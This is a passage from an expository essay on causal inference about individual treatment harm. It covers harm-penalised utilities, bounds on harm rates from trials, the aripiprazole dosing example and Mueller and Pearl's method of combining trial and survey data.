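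Identifying a quantile of individual effects also requires the joint distribution of treated and untreated outcomes, except under strong assumptions. If treatment never changes anybody's rank in the outcome distribution, the two separate distributions are enough. If the effects are symmetric around their mean, the median effect equals the CATE, so the median and CATE rules make the same treatment decisions.

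Without such assumptions, Cui and Han calculate a range for the quantile. When the range includes zero, they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, which means treating if the upper end is further from zero than the lower end. They applied this to the same job-training data with τ at 0.25 and reported results for six workers. Adding the assumption that people who would do well with training also tend to do well without it reversed the recommendation for four of them. For two workers, the ranges with and without this assumption don't overlap. An extra assumption should only narrow a range, so some of these estimates must be wrong.

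### Job counselling in France

Kallus avoids needing the joint distribution by settling for an upper bound on the average effect among the worst-affected tenth of a population. That tenth has the lowest average effect of any tenth, including the one with the lowest CATEs. If the average effect in the lowest-CATE tenth is negative, the average effect in the worst-affected tenth must be negative too.

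Kallus tested the idea on a French experiment with unemployed people, asking what would happen if intensive counselling moved from private agencies to a public one. The share who found work within six months would rise by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). Yet the average effect was negative, at 90% confidence, for a group making up 56% of the population, defined by characteristics such as age, education and work experience. When he used only four characteristics, he found no significant risk, so a result like that may just mean that too few characteristics were recorded.

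The finding is a stronger argument against making one decision for everybody than against the CATE rule. Given the same characteristics and accurate estimates, the CATE rule would keep people in the private programme if their expected effect was negative. Kallus acknowledges that treating only where the CATE is positive protects every recorded group on average, but says that organisations often can't tailor decisions this finely for practical, ethical or reputational reasons. Online platforms, for instance, usually either drop a new feature or launch it for everyone. For them, his measure is useful because it can reveal harm that the average effect doesn't show.

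### When the outcome distributions are identical

For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, the survival rate determines the whole outcome distribution. The mean of the worst-off share and equality-minded welfare therefore never rank the option with fewer survivors higher, so they add nothing to the CATE rule. A quantile may be even less informative. If 49% of a group recover with treatment and 21% without, the 10% quantile is "not recovered" either way.

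Every objective that depends only on the spread of outcomes therefore gives the two treatments with 80% survival the same score, whatever its penalty, quantile or weights. The spread of effects does differ between them. On the figures that Richens and colleagues assume, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth is zero under treatment 1 and −1 under treatment 2, because ten in every hundred patients die under treatment 2 but would have lived without it. But the −1 depends on their assumption about who has the allergy. Kallus shows in *What's the Harm?* that for yes-or-no outcomes the average effect on the worst-affected group depends only on the overall average effect and the harm rate, so anyone using this measure must first find out the harm rate.

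## The case for giving individual harm extra weight

Two treatments can have the same survival rate even when only one of them kills patients who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues want an objective that distinguishes between these treatments, so they subtract a penalty for individual harm.

Their reason is that people care about why a bad outcome happened as well as how bad it was. A death from the disease and a death from the drug are equally bad for the patient, but the doctor caused only the second. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from the trolley problem, in which a driver can save five people by steering a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Someone who thinks the driver should stay on course regards killing as much worse than letting die. The medical principle "do no harm" is a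 milder form of the same view.

### Harm and benefit relative to a default

On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues quantify this harm by comparing the action with a default action, ā, so the result can depend on which default is chosen.

Let U(a) be the person's utility under action a. If a person with characteristics x receives action a and has outcome y, the harm is

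h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a)) | X = x, Y(a) = y].

The calculation requires a structural causal model, which gives each outcome as a fixed function of the action, the recorded characteristics and some hidden traits. The analyst uses the actual outcome to infer which hidden traits the person probably has, then keeps those traits fixed and works out what would have happened under the default action. If the default would have led to a better outcome, the difference counts as harm. Otherwise the harm is zero, and any difference counts as benefit.

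Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to survive the disease, a patient killed by the drug had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. Before treatment, the doctor can only average over the possible outcomes, which gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as the harm rate.

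For outcomes other than life and death, the two measures differ. The harm rate counts the people who lose, while expected harm also counts how much they lose. For people with characteristics x, expected harm and expected benefit are

H(a, x) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a)) | X = x]

B(a, x) = E[max(0, U(a) − U(ā)) | X = x].

### Why expected utility ignores the split

Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U(a) | X = x] − E[U(ā) | X = x] = B(a, x) − H(a, x).

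Each person's difference in utility, U(a) − U(ā), is either a gain or a loss, so it equals their benefit minus their harm. Averaging over everybody shows that the average difference in utility equals average benefit minus average harm. A trial can measure the average difference because it depends only on average utility under each action. Average benefit and average harm also depend on which outcomes belong to the same person.

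In the earlier wage example, if ranks stay the same, all five workers gain 100 dollars from the training course, so the expected benefit is 100 and the expected harm is 0. If four workers gain 200 and the top earner loses 300, the expected benefit is 160 and the expected harm is 60. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 100 in both cases, so someone who maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit.

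### The harm-penalised utility

To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract harm a second time, with a weight λ:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y).

They call V the harm-penalised utility and λ the harm aversion. By the theorem, maximising the average of V means choosing the action with the largest

B(a, x) − (1 + λ) H(a, x).

One unit of harm now cancels 1 + λ units of benefit. The default scores zero because benefit and harm are measured relative to it, so a treatment scores higher than the default only if its benefit is more than 1 + λ times its harm. In the wage example, a weight above about 1.67 rules out the course that costs the top earner 300 dollars. The course that raises everybody's pay harms nobody, so no weight rules it out.

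Both treatments have 80% survival, and any positive weight also breaks this tie in favour of treatment 1. The choice is harder when survival differs. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, half of whom would have survived untreated. In every hundred patients, it saves 45 and kills 5 who would have lived, while treatment 1 saves 30 and kills nobody. Treatment 2 scores 45 − 5(1 + λ) and treatment 1 scores 30, so a doctor who sets the weight λ above 2 still chooses treatment 1. That choice avoids five deaths caused by treatment, but ten more patients in every hundred die overall.

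### Asymmetric utilities

Ben-Michael and colleagues reach nearly the same rule by assigning a value to treating each of the four types of patient. Treating a patient whom it saves is worth u_g, and treating one whom it kills is worth −u_l. Treating anyone else is worth nothing, and every treatment costs c. If analysts knew the harm rate, the best policy would be to treat when

CATE(x) ≥ ((u_l − u_g) / u_g) × P(harm | X = x) + c / u_g.

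If a loss and a gain count equally, the harm rate drops out and only the cost of treatment remains. If a loss counts for more, the CATE has to clear a higher threshold in groups where treatment harms more people. With no treatment cost and u_g = 1, the rule is to treat when the share saved is at least u_l times the share killed. If the default is not to treat, this is the harm-penalised rule with λ = u_l − 1. The formula also allows u_l to be smaller than u_g. A doctor with those values would rather risk killing a patient than fail to save one, and would treat some groups in which the CATE is negative.

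They tried different values on records of 5,735 intensive-care patients. Doctors had given 2,184 of them right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure that passes a tube into the artery to the lungs. The researchers estimate that the procedure raised deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.2), although it may save some patients. They considered simple rules under which doctors catheterise patients whose estimated chance of surviving two months is below a cutoff, with separate cutoffs for patients with and without a do-not-resuscitate order.

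When a loss counted the same as a gain, the rule assigned catheterisation only to patients without such an order whose estimated chance was below 50%. When a loss counted half as much, the rule assigned it to almost everyone without an order and most patients with one. As the weight on a loss rose towards twice that on a gain, the cutoff fell until nobody was assigned the procedure.

This sensitivity comes partly from how they handled the unknown harm rate. The data allow a range of values, so they chose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in that range. They measured this loss against catheterising no one when a loss counted for more than a gain, and against catheterising everyone otherwise. When they instead measured it against the best policy possible with full knowledge, the rule still catheterised some patients with a low chance of survival, even when a loss counted twice as much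 as a gain.

### An investment with three agents

Penalising harm is different from ordinary caution, though the two can look alike. Richens and colleagues show the difference with an investment example. Alice has invested 80 dollars, and her return follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 dollars and a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly 10 dollars to whatever the market returns, or cancel the investment and give her back the 80 dollars. The default is to leave the investment alone.

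An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20. The expected return rises to 2,000 dollars, but if she would have lost 100 dollars on the original investment, she now loses 2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. Multiplying the investment by K multiplies its variance by K², so the score is 100K − 10,000K² times the penalty. The best K is 1 divided by 200 times the penalty. Adding 10 dollars raises the mean to 110 and leaves the variance at 10,000. Cancelling gives 80 dollars with no variance. The scores at four penalties are:

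| Penalty per unit of variance | Best multiple of the investment | Add 10 dollars | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 125 (K = 2.5) | 90 | 80 |
| 0.003 | 83.3 (K = 1.67) | 80 | 80 |
| 0.0035 | 71.4 (K = 1.43) | 75 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 50 (K = 1) | 60 | 80 |

Adding 10 dollars is never the best option. It beats cancelling only if the penalty is below 0.003, and beats the best multiple only if the penalty is between about 0.0032 and 0.0078. The risk-averse assistant therefore enlarges the investment when the penalty is low and cancels it when the penalty is high. It refuses the certain 10-dollar gain because Alice would still bear all the market risk, and that risk counts against the trade as if the assistant had caused it.

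The refusal depends on the figures and on the assistant having to pick one option. Adding 10 dollars always beats leaving the investment alone. If cancelling returned 60 dollars instead of 80, a risk-averse assistant with a penalty of 0.004 would make the clever trade. An assistant that cancels is more cautious than Alice. If she judges risk in the same way, her decision to invest 80 dollars for an expected 100 implies a penalty below 0.002. With a penalty that low, the assistant multiplies her investment by at least 2.5.

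A harm-averse assistant penalises only losses relative to the default. The clever trade adds 10 dollars and can't leave Alice worse off, so it causes no harm. Multiplying the investment by K causes harm when the market return is negative. The expected harm is 8.33 dollars for each unit of K above 1, or about 158 dollars at K = 20. At that K, the assistant multiplies the investment until the weight on harm reaches about 11.9, then switches to the clever trade. It never cancels the investment, because Alice would lose whatever the market would have paid above 80 dollars.

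Even with a weight of 10, the harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20, leaving Alice with a 16% chance of a loss 20 times as large as she would otherwise have had. This result reflects a utility function that values every dollar equally. If large losses would ruin her, the utility function should account for that, and the harm penalty is not a substitute for doing so.

Harm is also unusually easy to measure in this example. After the market closes, Alice can see what the original investment would have returned, and she could judge the assistant against that. A doctor has no comparable way to find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug.

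### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

The medical application concerns the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Richens and colleagues used a dose-response model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016). The model is based on five randomised trials, which gave 1,581 patients with schizoaffective disorder either a placebo or up to 30 mg of the drug a day. Doctors scored 30 symptoms from 1 to 7 before and after treatment. On the fitted curve, the average improvement over placebo rises to 10.4 points at 19.3 mg a day, then declines slightly.

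An average curve doesn't show who does worse on the drug, so the harm calculation needs a model of individual patients. Richens and colleagues assume that a patient's improvement at dose a is

Y(a) = θ₁ a + θ₂ f(a) + ε,

where f is a smooth curve that lets the response level off. Each patient has their own θ₁ and θ₂, drawn from bell curves around the estimated averages of 0.937 and −1.156. The term ε covers everything else that affects the patient and is the same at every dose. The default is a dose of zero, at which only ε remains. Subtracting it leaves θ₁ a + θ₂ f(a) as the patient's own effect, and the drug harms the patient if this is negative.

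Without a penalty, the best dose is 19.3 mg. At a weight of 100, it falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that some dose reduces expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the treatment effect. Their formula and parameters put that dose at about 16.3 mg and give these figures, in points on the symptom scale:

| Dose (mg a day) | Average improvement over zero dose | Expected harm | Score at weight 100 |
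|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0052 | 9.88 |
| 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 10.19 |
| 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 10.14 |

The exchange looks favourable because the benefit curve is almost flat near its peak, while the modelled variation between patients keeps growing with the dose. A slightly lower dose therefore gives up little benefit. The exchange would also look favourable under any other penalty that rises with the dose, including one for side effects.

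Measured in points, the exchange is much less attractive. Lowering the dose from 19.3 to 16.3 mg gives up about 0.2 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of expected harm. This is worthwhile only to someone who considers harm more than forty times as important as improvement. A weight of 10 lowers the best dose by only about half a milligram.

"Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have at zero dose. It doesn't include side effects, so a patient whose symptoms improve by 15 points because of the drug but who develops severe restlessness counts as unharmed. Side effects are the usual reason for choosing a lower dose, and Crippa and Orsini mention them when they calculate that 10.4 mg achieves 80% of the maximum effect. A doctor can weigh side effects against benefit using average rates, without a model of what would have happened to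 each patient.

### Where the harm figure comes from

The expected harm of 0.0052 points depends on how much θ₁ and θ₂ vary between patients. Richens and colleagues use variances of 0.03 and 0.10, which they took from the meta-analysis. But Crippa and Orsini report these numbers as squared standard errors, which measure uncertainty about the average curve. With more trials, the squared standard errors would shrink towards zero, even if patients responded very differently from one another.

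The model also treats θ₁ and θ₂ as independent, although the meta-analysis gives a covariance of −0.05 between them. Errors in the two estimates partly cancel, so leaving out the covariance exaggerates the uncertainty. At 19.3 mg, the harm calculation uses a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the effect, while the published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.5. With a standard error of 1.5, the expected harm is practically zero, and even a weight of 100 would not change the dose.

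None of this shows that aripiprazole harms few patients. Within each trial group, the standard deviation of patients' changes in symptoms was between 18 and 29 points. The trials don't show how much of that variation comes from different responses to the drug, because each patient received only one dose. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points with or without the drug, and the average gain is 10.4. If each patient's two outcomes are perfectly correlated, everybody gains 10.4 points and the expected harm is zero. If the two outcomes are unrelated and follow bell curves, the expected harm is about 9.5 points and the expected benefit about 19.9. The harm-penalised rule would then select zero dose over 19.3 mg for any weight above about 1.1.

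Both extremes are unlikely, but the study's assumption that ε is the same at every dose is close to the favourable one. It implies that everything affecting a patient's symptoms, apart from the response to the drug, would have been the same without treatment. A patient who had a bad month for unrelated reasons would have had an equally bad month on placebo. This is a reasonable way to separate the drug's effect from other events, but estimating the size of the remaining variation requires evidence about patients that the standard errors don't provide.

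Newer data on average effects also change the dose more than the harm penalty does. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* pools 12 aripiprazole studies with 3,228 participants and finds that the benefit levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, with 10.2 mg achieving 95% of the maximum effect. The estimated plateau ranged from 10 to 20 mg when the analysts changed how the curve could bend. Still, an analyst who started from this curve would have little reason to consider 19.3 mg.

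### How large the weight should be

A weight of 100 would be extreme for decisions about life and death. A doctor using it would refuse a drug that saved a hundred patients for each one it killed, because the benefit has to exceed 101 times the harm. If staying on course is the default in the trolley problem, a driver who could save five people by killing one should turn only if the weight is below 4. The cautious doctor in Dawid and Senn's example, who requires three patients saved for each one harmed, uses a weight of 2. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights up to 1.

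Richens and colleagues defend the large weight by arguing that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. Regulators expect benefits to outweigh risks by a comfortable margin, but those risks are mainly side effects. A required ratio of benefits to side effects doesn't apply to a measure that leaves side effects out.

The weight also can't be chosen separately from the model of harm. A weight of 100 changed the aripiprazole dose by only 2 mg because the modelled harm was about one two-thousandth of the benefit. If patients' outcomes with and without the drug were unrelated, the same weight would rule out the drug. A committee that adopted a weight because it gave sensible doses in one model could find that the same weight ruled out treatment in a revised model, even if the trial results hadn't changed.

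A better way to set the weight would be to ask people how many patients a drug should save for each one it kills. Patients can answer that without knowing any statistics. But a doctor still couldn't tell from the answer whether a particular drug meets the standard.

### When the environment changes

A simpler alternative, described earlier, is to score a death under treatment 2 lower than a death under treatment 1, which requires no causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that this approach can fail when the environment changes, even if the decision-maker learns again from new data. Their argument applies to any rule based on the average of a score J(a, x, y) that depends on the action, the person's characteristics and the outcome, including the CATE rule and rewards learned from doctors' feedback.

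An action is called strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it and still choose such an action. The harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful as long as the weight on harm is positive, because the other action would score higher.

In one theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the user's own utility. They assume that the default and some other action overlap, meaning that each one's best outcome is better than the other's worst. They then construct a new environment in which both actions have the same expected utility, but the non-default action helps some people and hurts others. The default causes no harm by definition. The agent is indifferent between the two, so it may choose the harmful one.

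This can happen only when two actions tie. An agent that maximises expected utility never picks an action when a better one is available, so an alternative can at most equal the action it picks. If treatment 2 saved one more patient in ten thousand than treatment 1, choosing it would not be strictly harmful, even though it would still kill about ten patients in a hundred who would have lived. The agent could also break a tie by choosing the less harmful action, without losing expected utility, if it knew which one that was. The theorem therefore gives no reason to accept a lower survival rate to reduce harm.

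The other theorem covers every score J. Suppose half the patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug A or drug B. In one world, of every hundred patients, drug A kills ten who would have lived untreated, and drug B kills none. In another, drug A still kills ten, but drug B kills twenty. A trial would show the same survival rates in both worlds, so an agent that maximises the average of J ranks the drugs the same way in both. It is therefore strictly harmful in the first world if it chooses A, and in the second if it chooses B.

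This is a sound argument against relying on a fixed score for deaths under each drug. Such a score assumes something about who would have survived, and it can't adjust if who would have survived changes while the survival rates stay the same. But Richens and colleagues state the theorem too broadly when they apply it to any objective. A score of 1 for the default and 0 for everything else also depends only on the action, the characteristics and the outcome, and an agent that maximises it always chooses the default, which is never strictly harmful. Their proof avoids this case by limiting the agent's choices, at one point to a single action and a lottery between another action and the default. The theorem needs that restriction, although the exception matters little in practice because an agent that never treats anyone is useless.

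Both theorems establish only that some harmful change exists, not how likely it is. The proofs use a change constructed to defeat the objective in question. Richens and colleagues give one concrete example, in which a risk-averse agent chooses the aripiprazole dose. They add a source of variation that is large in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises, and report that the agent's dose is then both less effective and more harmful than the dose with the highest average benefit.

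With their parameters, their equation for this change gives the opposite result on harm. A very risk-averse agent would choose about 17 mg, where the expected harm is 0.59 points, compared with 0.87 at 19.3 mg. Their conclusion does follow if a single random term drives all the variation, since the expected harm is then 0.14 points at about 17 mg and 0.10 at 19.3 mg. The agent would choose the same dose in both versions because the average improvement and its variance at each dose are the same. Whether that dose is the more harmful one depends on how each patient's outcomes at different doses are assumed to be related.

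A harm-averse agent faces the same difficulty with drugs A and B. It can't tell from the trial data which world it is in, so it can avoid the more harmful drug only if someone gives it the correct causal model. The guarantee for the harm-penalised utility assumes that the agent has this model after every change, while the agents it is compared with have only the data. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the model is rarely known in complex settings, and suggest penalising the largest harm that the data allow. For drugs A and B, that is twenty deaths in a hundred in both worlds, so the penalty would not help the agent choose between them.

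## Can individual harm be measured?

The trial results for drugs A and B were the same in both worlds because each patient in a trial gets only one treatment. A trial with millions of patients, in which everyone takes their randomly assigned treatment and nobody drops out, would show exactly what share of each kind of patient recovers with treatment and what share recovers without it. But the harm rate also depends on how many of the untreated patients who recovered would have recovered on the treatment too, which even this trial would not show.

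Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data fix only a range for it.

### The range that a trial allows

Among patients with the same characteristics, let p be the recovery rate with treatment, q the recovery rate without it, and s the share who would recover either way. Everyone who recovers untreated either would recover either way or is someone whom treatment would harm. So

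harm rate = q − s.

A trial reveals p and q but not s. Since patients who recover either way count towards both recovery rates, s can't exceed the smaller of p and q. At that maximum, the harm rate is zero if treatment raises recovery on average, and q − p, or minus the CATE, if it lowers recovery. There is also a minimum for s. If p and q add up to more than 100%, some patients must recover either way, at least p + q − 1 of them. Otherwise s can be zero. The harm rate is then at most 1 − p in the first case and q in the second. Together,

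max(0, −CATE) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

The harm rate can't exceed either the untreated recovery rate or the treated failure rate, because everyone harmed by treatment would recover without it and fail to recover with it.

In the example from Dawid and Senn, 49% recover with treatment and 21% without. The lower limit is zero because the CATE is positive, and the upper limit is the smaller of 21% and 51%. Out of 100 patients, the two extremes are:

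| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 21 | 0 |
| Recover only with treatment | 28 | 49 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 21 |
| Recover under neither | 51 | 30 |

Every harm rate between 0 and 21% fits the trial equally well. In general, the width of the range is the smallest of the four rates p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q. The range shrinks to a single value only if one option always works or always fails. It is widest, from 0 to 50%, when half the patients recover under each option. It is narrow for rare outcomes. For example, if only 2% of treated patients die, treatment can't have killed more than 2%.

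*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lung-cancer trial in which severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients who had the drug pembrolizumab added to chemotherapy and in 65.8% of the placebo group. Based on these rates, the share of patients who would have a severe adverse event with pembrolizumab but not without it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 34.2%.

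### Narrowing the range with recorded characteristics

Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the 49% and 21% example into two equal groups:

| | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 90% | 30% | 0 to 10% |
| Negative test | 8% | 12% | 4 to 12% |
| All patients | 49% | 21% | 2 to 11% |

The analyst calculates the limits within each group and then averages them, which narrows the range for all patients from 0–21% to 2–11%. The lower limit rises because treatment does more harm than good among patients who test negative. The upper limit falls because few patients with a positive test fail on the treatment. The narrower range also applies to a patient who hasn't taken the test.

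Some characteristics do not narrow the range between the limits. Dawid and Senn's formulas show that the lower limit rises only if treatment, on average, helps some groups and hurts others. The upper limit falls only if the two recovery rates add up to more than 100% in some groups and less than 100% in others.

Kallus proves that no method can narrow the range for the harm rate further using only the outcomes and the recorded characteristics. In a simulation with seven characteristics, he varied how well they predicted the outcome. When they predicted nothing, the range ran from 0 to 50%. As they became more predictive, the range shrank towards a single value of 25%.

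He also applied the method to the French job-counselling experiment, which compared standard benefits, publicly run counselling and privately run counselling. For each pair of programmes, he calculated limits on the harm rate for a change in either direction. For changes from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, and from private to public counselling, the lower limit was zero when he ignored the participants' characteristics. When he used them, all three lower limits and their lower confidence bounds were above zero, so each of these changes would leave some people without work who would otherwise have found it. The characteristics predicted employment weakly, so they narrowed the ranges only somewhat.

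When effects are estimated from many characteristics, some will be negative by chance even if the treatment helps everybody. Kallus guards against this by using one part of the data to learn which people have negative effects and another to measure the average effect on such people. If he sorts people wrongly, the lower limit tends to come out too low, so he may miss some harm but is unlikely to report harm that isn't there.

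When everybody switches to the new option, the lower limit on harm is the share of people with a negative CATE multiplied by their average loss. A lower limit above zero therefore means only that the CATE is negative for some recorded group. If a policy treats only groups with a positive CATE, as the CATE rule does, the lower limit is always zero. Trial data on the recorded characteristics can therefore never prove that such a policy harms anyone, though they usually can't rule it out either.

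### Outcomes on a scale

For wages, blood pressure or symptom scores, the average effect says even less about how many people lose. Let F₁(y) be the share of people whose outcome is at or below y with treatment, and F₀(y) the share without it. If outcomes vary continuously and higher is better, the limits are

max over y of [F₁(y) − F₀(y)] ≤ harm rate ≤ 1 + min over y of [F₁(y) − F₀(y)].

The analyst compares the shares of treated and untreated people who fall below each level of the outcome. If 30% of treated people and 20% of untreated people earn less than 1,000 dollars, treatment must have harmed at least 10% of people. If 20% of treated people and 50% of untreated people earn less than that, at least 30% must have gained, so treatment can have harmed at most 70%. As with recovery rates, the analyst can calculate these limits for each kind of person and then average them.

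The range is often very wide. In the earlier example of five workers, the training course raises the wage at every rank by 100 dollars. Yet three of the five could be worse off, if those earning 300, 400 and 500 dollars each lost 100 and the two lowest-paid rose to 500 and 600. If outcomes follow a bell curve and treatment raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the formula allows any harm rate from 0 to 80%. At 80%, the remaining 20% would have to gain at least 2.5 standard deviations on average, which is possible but would be strange for most treatments.

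Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, conclude that results for outcomes with more than two values tend to be uninformative without strong, untestable assumptions. Researchers often cannot determine even whether a treatment helps more people than it harms.

### What patients' own choices reveal

Mueller and Pearl get more information by combining a trial with a survey of similar patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In their example of a drug with zero average effect, 10% of patients die in each arm of the trial. If everyone in the survey survives, whether or not they took the drug, then the patients who died on the drug in the trial must be people who would have declined it, because those who choose it survive. They would have survived without it, because those who decline it survive too. The drug therefore kills one patient in ten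 and, because the average effect is zero, saves another one in ten.

Now suppose everyone in the survey who took the drug died and everyone who declined it survived. The drug can't have saved anybody, because those who would take it die on it and those who would decline it survive without it. With a zero average effect, it can't have harmed anybody either.

Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease, which works equally well for men and women in a trial. The survey covers 2,000 women and 2,000 men, of whom 70% chose the drug:

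| Survivors | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, assigned the drug | 489 of 1,000 (49%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |
| Trial, assigned no drug | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |
| Survey, chose the drug | 378 of 1,400 (27%) | 980 of 1,400 (70%) |
| Survey, declined the drug | 420 of 600 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

The CATE is 28 percentage points for both sexes. From the trial alone, the harm rate for each sex could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. Combining the trial with the survey gives a harm rate of zero for women and 21% for men.

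An example with 100 men shows why. In the survey, 70 of them take the drug and 49 of those survive. In the trial, when all 100 take it, 49 still survive. Since the number of survivors doesn't rise, the 30 men who would have declined the drug must all die if they take it. In the survey, 21 of those 30 survive without the drug, so it would kill these 21.

The same subtraction gives the survivors in every group, out of 100 women and 100 men:

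| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 women inclined to take it | 19 | 0 |
| 30 women inclined to decline it | 30 | 21 |
| 70 men inclined to take it | 49 | 0 |
| 30 men inclined to decline it | 0 | 21 |

The drug can't harm the women inclined to take it, because all of them would die without it, or the women inclined to decline it, because all of them would survive with it. It saves 28 in every 100 women and harms none, while in every 100 men it saves 49 and kills 21.

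A more direct calculation also gives the lower limit for men. Of 100 men, 70 survive if they choose freely, and 49 survive if they all take the drug. Treatment differs only for the men who would have declined the drug, so taking it must kill at least 21 of them.

### Free choice as a characteristic

In this calculation, a patient's inclination serves as one more recorded characteristic, like the result of the blood test. The survey reveals it because patients there get what they want. The trial reveals what happens when some patients get what they don't want, although nobody recorded which patients those were. Dawid and Senn show that subtraction recovers the missing rate. Among patients inclined to decline, the recovery rate with treatment is

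(recovery rate in the treated arm − share of survey patients who took the treatment and recovered) / share who declined.

This is (0.49 − 0.49)/0.30 = 0 for men and (0.49 − 0.19)/0.30 = 1 for women. A similar formula gives the recovery rate without treatment among patients inclined to take it. The analyst then calculates the ordinary limits for each of the two groups and averages them.

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the warning about men doesn't require comparing the same man's outcomes with and without the drug. The drug lowers the death rate from 100% to 30% among men inclined to take it, and raises it from 30% to 100% among men inclined to decline it. Both changes are ordinary average effects, and the second shows which men the drug endangers. How to treat a man whose inclination is unknown is a separate question.

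Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers to produce exact answers, which is why they used 489 surviving women rather than 490. Each range narrows to a single value because every group has an option under which everyone lives or everyone dies. Every man would die under the option he did not choose, so his choice shows which option would kill him.

Dawid and Senn give a less clear-cut example with the same trial results. Of every 100 survey patients, 70 take the drug, of whom 20 recover, and 30 decline it, of whom 10 recover. The harm rate could then be anything from 0 to 12%. That range is narrower than 0 to 21%, but it still doesn't show whether the drug harms anyone.

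### What combining the data assumes

The subtraction is valid only if a patient who chooses the drug does as well on it as they would have if a trial had assigned it to them. This is the consistency assumption again, and it fails if taking part in a trial changes how patients respond.

The trial and the survey must also cover patients with the same inclinations and the same chances of recovery. Dawid and Senn find this even less plausible than the usual assumption that trial participants resemble the patients a doctor sees. Trials have entry criteria, and people with a strong preference may refuse to be randomised. The evidence of harm to men comes from the gap between 70% survival in the survey and 49% on the drug in the trial. If the men in the survey were healthier to begin with, the drug would not explain some or all of that gap.

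The data can sometimes show that the survey and trial patients weren't comparable. The share of all survey patients who both take the drug and survive can't exceed the share of treated trial patients who survive, because the trial's treated arm also includes patients who would have chosen the drug. For men, both shares are 49%. A survey share of 55% would have been inconsistent with the trial. But passing this check doesn't show that the patients were comparable.

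Random error matters less in this example. With the numbers of patients that Mueller and Pearl assume, a 95% confidence interval for the lower limit on the share of men harmed would run from about 17% to 25%, so the conclusion that the drug kills some men would still hold.

A researcher can avoid combining two sources by asking trial participants which treatment they would prefer before assigning one at random. The trial then directly measures how well each treatment works for people with each preference. Sarvet and Stensrud cite such designs but note that trials rarely record preferences. The doctor would also need to ask future patients which treatment they prefer, and their answers would have to mean the same as the participants' answers.

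### Assumptions about the joint distribution

Without such data, an analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about how a patient's two outcomes go together. It often seems reasonable that they are positively related, because a robust patient has a better chance with or without treatment. The odds ratio measures this relationship. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of recovering with treatment are five times as high for patients who would recover without it as for those who would not. For recovery rates of 49% and 21%, different assumptions give these harm rates:

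| Assumption | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 21% |
| No negative correlation (odds ratio at least 1) | 0 to 10.7% |
| Outcomes unrelated (odds ratio exactly 1) | 10.7% |
| Odds ratio at least 5 | 0 to 4.6% |
| Treatment never harms anyone | 0 |

The trial provides no evidence for one row over another, because all of them are consistent with 49% and 21%. An analyst who reports a harm rate below 5% based on the fourth row is reporting a judgement about biology. That judgement may be sound, but a larger trial would neither support nor undermine it.

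The assumption that the two outcomes are not negatively related can also be badly wrong. In Mueller and Pearl's example, no man would survive both with and without the drug, which is the strongest negative relationship the trial results allow. Someone who made this assumption would have concluded that the drug kills at most 10.7% of men, about half the true figure.

The assumption in the last row is called monotonicity. Under it, treatment harms no one, and the share of patients saved equals the CATE. A negative CATE in any group refutes monotonicity, but the assumption can still be false when the CATE is positive in every group. It is also a strong assumption in the models that Watson and Beckers study. In these models, once every cause is fixed, a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent random events, like two coin tosses. Monotonicity then holds only if every patient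 is either certain to recover with treatment or certain not to recover without it.

They propose a condition better suited to such models, namely that no hidden trait makes an outcome nearly certain. If every patient's chance of recovering is between 5% and 95% under each option, their approach gives a harm rate between 3.4% and 17.8% for the same trial results. If that chance is between 10% and 90%, the range narrows to between 6.2% and 15.0%.

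The lower limit is higher because of the assumed margin, not because of new evidence of harm. If every patient has some chance of recovering untreated and some chance of failing on the treatment, then some patients will recover untreated but fail on the treatment, whatever the treatment does. Data can rule out a margin that is too large but can't show that a smaller one is correct. In this example, the margin can't exceed 21%, because the average chance of recovering untreated would then be higher than the trial found.

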